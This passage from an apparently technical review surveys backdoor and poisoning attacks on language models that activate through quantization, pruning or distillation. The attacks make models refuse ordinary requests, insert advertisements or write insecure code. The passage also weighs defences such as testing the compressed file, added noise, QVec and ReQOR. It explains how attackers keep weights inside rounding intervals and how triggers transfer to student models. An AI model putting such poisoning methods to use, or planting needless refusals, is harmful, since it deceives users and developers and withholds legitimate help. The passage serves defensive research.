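Egashira and colleagues tested defences only against a version of the attack that makes the pruned model comply with harmful requests. In one test, the user calibrated the pruning method on harmful requests paired with refusals. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, this reduced the attack's success rate from 36–89% to below 4% and lowered benchmark scores by about 3.6 points. The same calibration hardly changed the results with Wanda.

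Another experiment restored 5% of the weights after pruning. When these were exactly the weights that the attacker had used for the repair, the attack's success rate fell to between 0% and 14%, but a real user would have to guess which weights those were. Restoring the lowest-scoring 5% in the published model was less reliable, with attack success rates from 3% to 75%.

The most effective defence was to fine-tune the pruned model on an equal mixture of general instructions and refusals of harmful requests, which brought the attack's success close to zero within five training steps. Fine-tuning on general instructions alone did not help.

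These results may not carry over to refusals or advertisements. Calibrating on refusals could make an over-refusal attack worse. But ordinary instruction data is full of helpful answers without brand names, so fine-tuning on it might work better against these attacks than it did against harmful compliance.

The choice of calibration data can matter even when the user isn't trying to defend the model. After SparseGPT pruned it to 50% sparsity using Open-Platypus, a collection of reasoning tasks, Qwen refused 28.3% of the time instead of 67.8% and mentioned McDonald's 30.7% of the time instead of 62.1%. Wanda again changed little.

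### Pruning a model poisoned through data alone

If a poisoned model has no repair for pruning to remove, pruning might damage the planted behaviour along with everything else. Li and colleagues applied Wanda to the AutoPoison model they had also quantized. Mentions of McDonald's fell from 20% to 1%, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.10 to 2.20. A model that damaged would be of little use, so the test gives little evidence of whether lighter pruning would remove the advertising.

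There seems to be no published test of pruning on a model poisoned through data alone to refuse ordinary requests. The closest evidence comes from models trained to refuse when a prompt contains a trigger. In *BackdoorLLM*, pruning Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered the average refusal rate on triggered prompts from 84.1% to 27.2%, while perplexity rose from 7.66 to 11.93. In the same table, the refusal rate after 4-bit quantization was 81.5%. *CROW* reports a rate of only 39.5% after quantization for what appear to be the same five backdoors, so its evidence that quantization weakens them is less reliable than it looked.

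Heavy pruning does not always suppress planted behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to respond negatively when a trigger appears. Removing half of the attention heads or half of certain other layers lowered the rate of such responses from 46% to about 26%. At 90% pruning, the rate rose to between 61% and 81%, but the models then scored no better than chance on MMLU, so the judge may have been classifying garbled text as negative.

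### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Poison in the teacher can therefore reach a student whose developer never saw the poisoned data.

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that needs no trigger and makes a model advertise an invented company called Gibble. They poisoned 50 of the 10,000 examples used to train a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, then trained a student model with 2 billion weights on the larger model's answers.

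| Model | Advertisements on distillation tasks | Advertisements on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 69.2% | 5.6% |
| Student | 73.6% | 33.4% |

The difference on the distillation tasks is within the variation between training runs, but the increase on unseen tasks is much too large for that. The increase can be explained by the larger share of advertisements in the student's training data. About 69% of the student's examples would have contained advertisements if the teacher advertised at its measured rate, compared with only 0.5% of the teacher's own training examples. Distillation can thus turn a low poison ratio into a very high one. The attacker needed some knowledge of the distillation tasks, because the poisoned examples used the same kinds of prompts.

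No comparable experiment seems to exist for refusals without a trigger, and the results for triggered refusals are mixed. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used teacher models that refused at least 99% of triggered prompts. Student models trained on the teachers' written answers refused 0% to 3%. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on Dolly prompts refused 19% to 85.5%, although they had seen no examples of the backdoor.

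Triggers often fail to carry over to the student because they rarely occur in distillation prompts. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) avoids this by building the trigger from several individually common words. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) varied whether the distillation prompts contained the trigger, the rare string "tq". Without it, the backdoor did not transfer. When 150 of 3,000 prompts ended with the string, students refused 95% to 97% of new prompts with the same ending. The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor nearly as well from the 150 poisoned examples without any teacher.

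An over-refusal attack without a trigger would not face this obstacle, because the teacher would refuse ordinary distillation prompts and the student would learn from those refusals. The attack might therefore spread as easily as the Gibble advertisements, unless the student's developer noticed the refusals and removed them.

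## Protections that have been tested, and what is known of real cases

The simplest protection against a compression-triggered attack is to test the model in the form people will run. The attacker hides the behaviour only at full precision, so anyone who asks the compressed version ordinary questions can see it. But testing does not repair the model, and one model can have dozens of compressed versions. Researchers have therefore also looked for ways to remove the hidden behaviour without knowing what it is.

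### Testing the compressed model

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* lists four conditions for a successful attack: security testing happens at full precision, the user quantizes the model afterwards, the misbehaviour looks like an ordinary model limitation, and standard quality scores stay acceptable. Testing the quantized model removes the first condition, however the attacker hid the behaviour.

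A short test can detect a strong attack. If a quantized model refuses 25% of ordinary requests, the chance that 20 answers include no refusals is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A weaker attack requires more answers. One of the pruned Mistral models mentioned McDonald's in only 1.7% of its answers, so a test of 20 answers would miss the advertising about 71% of the time. A tester would need roughly 175 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

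Running the quantized and full-precision models on the same questions helps reveal an attack. *AGENTQ* recommends comparing them under every quantization setting and treating any difference as a warning. Its case study offered one model with 9 billion weights through two web services that differed only in their quantization settings. The 16-bit service behaved well, while the NF4 service carried out the attack. Both used identical files on disk, so checking the files for alterations would not have revealed the problem.

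That attack also needs a trigger in the prompt. Without one, the agents never chose the attacker's tool, so *AGENTQ* suggests combining the comparison with a search for triggers. Refusals and advertisements that appear in answers to ordinary questions should be easier to find.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) applies the same idea to adapters. Its defence runs an adapter on both the full-precision model and the user's chosen quantized model, then counts the new mistakes on a task with known answers. Inspecting the adapter's weights was much less useful because their statistics stayed close to those of a harmless adapter.

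Testing a model takes more work when it has many versions. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights that one publisher offered in 23 quantized formats. Asking each version 1,500 questions would produce 34,500 answers, all of which a judge model would have to read to count refusals. Testing a single format takes less work but may miss an attack aimed at another one.

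The name of a format doesn't fully describe the file either. Liu and Tsai found that this publisher's Q4_K_M files for Qwen3.5 differed from the software's standard recipe in 75 to 100 of each model's tensors (its separate arrays of weights). Testing someone else's Q4_K_M version provides useful evidence, but it is best to test the file that will run.

The tester also has to look for the right behaviour. Benchmarks such as MMLU barely detect refusals or advertisements, and a search for "McDonald's" would miss an advertisement for another company. Seo and colleagues point out that a real defender may not know whether anyone has attacked the model, how, or why. This seems manageable for the two behaviours considered here, because needless refusals are easy to recognize and a brand that appears in a quarter of the answers to unrelated questions should stand out in a comparison of word counts.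 The problem is more serious for subtle behaviours, such as a slight bias on one topic.

### Adding noise before quantization

Ma and colleagues, who attacked image classifiers in 2021, found that they could weaken their own attack by adding small random numbers to the weights before quantizing them. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* credits them with the idea. (*Mind the Gap* credits Shu and colleagues instead, apparently by mistake, since their paper is about poisoned data.)

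Noise works because the attack depends on each weight staying inside its interval. In the earlier example, the weight 0.31 had an interval from 0.20 to 0.60 and became 0.4 after quantization. Suppose the repair step has pushed this weight down to the edge of its interval, 0.20. Noise of -0.01 moves it to 0.19, which rounds to 0, while noise of +0.01 leaves it rounding to 0.4. If a model has many such weights, about half will round to 0 and half to 0.4, so their average will be close to 0.20, the value in the well-behaved published model. This may be why noise can restore the published model's behaviour instead of only damaging the attacker's.

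Egashira and colleagues tested this on the version of Phi-2 that they had trained to write insecure code after quantization. The table gives the amount of noise as its standard deviation. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Noise | Secure code in LLM.int8() | HumanEval score in LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

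At full precision and without noise, the same model wrote secure code 98.0% of the time and scored 48.7% on HumanEval. Noise of 0.001 therefore removed almost all of the attack's effect without visibly harming the model's performance. Noise of 0.01 produced the highest security score but ruined the model's ability to program. The researchers warn that noise could have effects that benchmarks don't capture.

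In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues found that noise also works for GGUF formats, but that the best amount depends more on the model than on the format. Qwen2.5-3B needed a noise level of 0.001, while Llama-3.1-8B needed only 0.0001 and was noticeably damaged by 0.001. This may be because the intervals in this Llama model are only about half as wide as those in the Qwen model.

The researchers found these amounts by trying several and measuring the attack's effect with each. A user who doesn't know the attack can't do this, which Seo and colleagues count as a major weakness. But a user could choose the largest amount that leaves benchmark scores intact, and this rule would have given an effective amount for all three models above.

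### Does noise stop refusals and advertisements?

The main noise results in both papers by Egashira and colleagues concern insecure code. Yang and colleagues later tested noise of 0.001 on refusals and advertisements in Gemma-2B:

| Quantizer | McDonald's mentions, no noise | McDonald's mentions, noise | Refusals, no noise | Refusals, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 92.9% | 2.7% | 25.9% | 7.2% |
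| FP4 | 80.4% | 0.07% | 60.7% | 3.7% |
| NF4 | 89.3% | 0.07% | 39.5% | 7.1% |

The advertising almost disappeared. Refusals fell sharply but stayed above the original model's 1.6% to 2.7%. The models lost little ability in LLM.int8() and FP4, at most 1.4 points on MMLU. In NF4, however, the score fell by 8.2 points for the advertising model and 5.3 for the refusing one.

Seo and colleagues tested noise on four newer models and averaged the results over the same three quantizers. Against the 2024 attack, noise of 0.001 left refusal rates of 1.3% to 3.1% and mentions of McDonald's below 0.5%. The noise also worked in most cases against the stronger attack by Song and colleagues. It cut refusals from 100% to 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B-it and from 95.1% to 0.4% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

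Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was the exception. Under Song and colleagues' attack, it refused 39.6% of requests without noise, 42.7% with noise of 0.0001 and 10.9% with noise of 0.001. The attack was much weaker on this model than on Gemma but withstood the noise better, so a high refusal rate is evidently not a good guide to how hard an attack will be to remove.

Noise has also had almost no effect on some attacks. When Yang and colleagues tried it on a 4-bit image classifier attacked with the method from *Qu-ANTI-zation*, the attack's success rate fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, although noise did reduce the success rate of the 8-bit version to 25.6%. The method trains the full-precision and quantized behaviour together instead of repairing the model within fixed intervals, which may be why noise did not help in the 4-bit case.

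### Correcting the rounding more precisely

Noise moves weights in random directions. Yang and colleagues' defence, QVec, moves them in the direction opposite to the rounding. If *W* is a published weight and *Q*(*W*) its quantized value, the user replaces the weight with

*W*′ = *W* − *α*(*Q*(*W*) − *W*)

and then quantizes *W*′. Take the repaired weight of 0.20 again, which would round up to 0.4. With *α* = 0.3, QVec changes it to 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.14, which rounds to 0. An unrepaired weight of 0.31 would change only to 0.283 and still round to 0.4. The correction therefore mostly affects weights near the edges of their intervals, where the repair step is likely to have left them.

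In Yang and colleagues' own tests on Gemma-2B, QVec reduced mentions of McDonald's to 0.07% with all three quantizers. Against refusals, it did no better than noise overall. The refusal rate in LLM.int8() was 3.4% with QVec and 7.2% with noise, but in FP4 it was 10.3% with QVec and 3.7% with noise.

They argue that noise is insufficient against insecure code, because StarCoder-1B with added noise wrote secure code only 48.4% of the time in LLM.int8(). This slightly understates how well noise worked. The published model scored just 49% at full precision, so noise had undone nearly all of the hidden change. QVec raised the quantized model's score to 77%, above that of the published model. In the two 4-bit formats, however, the model with added noise scored 10 to 16 points below the published model.

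Seo and colleagues compared several such defences with their own, ReQOR. Two of the others, QuantGuard and FlipGuard, also date from 2026. QuantGuard uses 1,000 harmless examples to relearn whether each weight should round up or down. FlipGuard changes the weights with the largest rounding errors.

ReQOR leaves the quantized weights alone and adds a correction beside them. It first runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts. At each layer, it gives the same input to the full-precision and quantized versions of that layer and records how their outputs differ. It then finds the directions in which the outputs differ most and restores the full-precision output along those directions. If *f*_F and *f*_Q are the full-precision and quantized versions of the layer, the corrected output for an input *z* is

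*f*_Q(*z*) + (*f*_F(*z*) − *f*_Q(*z*))*P*,

where *P* keeps only the chosen directions. If *P* kept every direction, the result would be the full-precision layer again. A small correction can be enough because attacked models concentrate the difference in a few directions. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, restoring the 32 most important directions in each layer cut mentions of McDonald's from 76.4% to zero, while restoring 32 random ones left 64.3%.

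The table shows Seo and colleagues' refusal results, averaged over their four models. The change in MMLU is relative to the attacked model with no defence, averaged over all the attacks they tested except the one in the last column. That attack, by Zhan and colleagues, uses very large weights to erase other weights, and its figures cover a separate set of models and behaviours.

| Defence | Refusals, 2024 attack | Refusals, Song and colleagues' attack | Change in MMLU, points | Success of the large-weight attack |
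|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 67.1% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 1.9% | 3.7% | −0.7 | 58.7% |
| QVec | 1.6% | 2.9% | −6.9 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 1.0% | 1.0% | +0.3 | 69.4% |
| FlipGuard | 3.8% | 23.9% | −1.9 | not reported |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1.6% | 4.4% | +1.3 | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | 1.4% | 3.2% | +2.2 | 0.3% |

Advertisements were easier to remove. Every defence in the table reduced mentions of McDonald's to below 3% in each model, except that FlipGuard left 15.8% in Gemma under Song and colleagues' attack.

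QuantGuard was the best at stopping refusals, and plain noise did nearly as well as the more elaborate methods. The large-weight attack is harder to stop. In the earlier example, a weight of 8 made the weights 0.8, 0.31 and -0.07 round to zero. Adding noise of 0.001 to any of these numbers makes no practical difference, and choosing another rounding doesn't help much because the next allowed value above 0 in that block is 4. ReQOR can still correct the model because it restores the layer's output instead of trying to find better quantized weights.

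ReQOR's larger version needs about 74% more memory than the quantized model alone, which defeats much of the purpose of quantizing. The version with 32 directions needs only about 3% more. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against an attacker who knows about it, who might design a model whose original and quantized versions hardly differ on harmless prompts. That would be difficult if the attacker wants the model to refuse or advertise on harmless prompts, but easier if the attack uses a trigger.

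These comparisons cover only LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. For GGUF, *Mind the Gap* tested adding noise as a defense on insecure code. Whoever converts the model has to add the noise before quantization, so someone who downloads a finished GGUF file can't use this defense.

### Cleaning poisoned data and poisoned models

None of these corrections is likely to help against ordinary data poisoning, because they make the quantized model behave more like the published one, and a model with ordinary poison already misbehaves at full precision. Yang and colleagues say that QVec does not cover such cases.

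A developer can instead try to remove the poisoned examples before training. Judging by the filtering tests described earlier, quality scoring would probably catch many unhelpful refusals but could miss a well-written advertisement.

Further training on clean data is another option. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the attackers' own repair step, which is clean fine-tuning with limits on how far the weights can move. In the 2024 experiments, Phi-2 refused only 0.67% of requests at full precision after this step, although its earlier training for the refusal attack had used only poisoned examples. A developer doesn't need the limits, and training without them should work at least as well. It should also clean the quantized model, as it did in the insecure-code experiment run without limits.

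The repair step uses clean answers to exactly the instructions that the attacker poisoned, which a real developer may not have. Ordinary instruction data should still help against a model that refuses or advertises on every subject, because nearly every clean example contradicts the poison. It is much less reliable against narrow attacks. Al Mamun and colleagues' medical chatbot still refused many questions from one group of patients after clean fine-tuning, and Xu and colleagues' backdoors survived further training.

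Fine-tuning a published model before quantizing it might also push weights out of the attacker's intervals. This isn't a reliable defense, since Dong and colleagues designed Q-Misalign to survive fine-tuning.

### What hubs and signatures can check

In 2024, Egashira and colleagues wrote that thorough evaluation of quantized models was "entirely absent" from popular sharing sites such as Hugging Face. They proposed that these sites test models for behaviour that appears only after quantization and ask developers to report how their models perform when quantized. A scan for malicious software would not detect such an attack, because the attack changes the model's weights and adds no malicious program.

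Some developers now digitally sign their models, which lets users confirm that a file comes from the named developer and that nobody has changed it since. But the signature usually covers the full-precision weights, while many people run a GGUF file that somebody else made from them. That person can sign the GGUF file too, which identifies who made it but doesn't prove that they converted the original honestly.

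One way to check is to repeat the conversion and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None of these recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion reliably. For 148 of them, the original weights and any sample text statistics used in quantization were available, but the computer and software settings were missing. This is partly because GGUF has no standard place to record them.

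The details matter because conversion is sensitive to tiny differences in arithmetic. Depending on the processor and software settings, a computer may round once or twice when it calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. The difference can change the scale that a k-quant search selects for a block, and therefore the stored weights. The effect on quality is negligible. In one test, perplexity was 10.750 with one setting and 10.744 with the other. But the files no longer match, so a legitimate conversion can look tampered with.

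The problem seems fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four collections by the same publisher. They failed with every Q4_K_M file when they used only the published descriptions, but they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor after supplying the exact recipe and arithmetic setting. Checks that don't require an exact match are less safe, because legitimate variation could hide random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical test missed a carefully targeted change.

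Repeating the conversion would expose a volunteer who adds a backdoor while quantizing, as in Chen and colleagues' attack. It would miss a malicious full-precision model, because even an honest volunteer's conversion of that model produces the same harmful file. Only testing how the file behaves can catch both attacks.

### Demonstrations, exposure and real attacks

The attacks on instruction data and compressed models described so far are demonstrations in which researchers themselves poisoned the data or altered the weights, then measured the result. These experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not whether anyone has used one to make a model refuse real users' requests or advertise to them.

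Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 k-quant models in 2025, which shows how common the format is but not how many of the models are dangerous. Liu and Tsai's sample from August 2026 is more recent, but it covers popular collections and does not provide a new total. They chose one typical file from each of the 198 collections, and 154 of these files used a k-quant or an I-quant, the GGUF types for which researchers have published attacks.

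Most people who download those files are probably looking for a model from a developer they have heard of. To reach them, an attacker would have to make a new model popular, persuade a well-known volunteer to convert it, or take over an established account. The 198 collections came from only 61 publishers, which makes each publisher a valuable target but also means that a few dozen careful publishers could test most of what people download.

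Victims of a real attack might not recognize it. A model that refuses a quarter of requests with plausible excuses looks much like a poor model, and users already expect quantization to lower quality. An investigator who measured a higher refusal rate after quantization would still need to rule out the ordinary damage from compression, which can raise the rate by a few percentage points.

The internal differences that ReQOR uses might provide stronger evidence of sabotage. Seo and colleagues found that these differences were larger in attacked models than in clean ones, and more concentrated in a few directions. They had a clean copy of each model for comparison, but someone investigating a suspicious upload would often have only the attacker's version.
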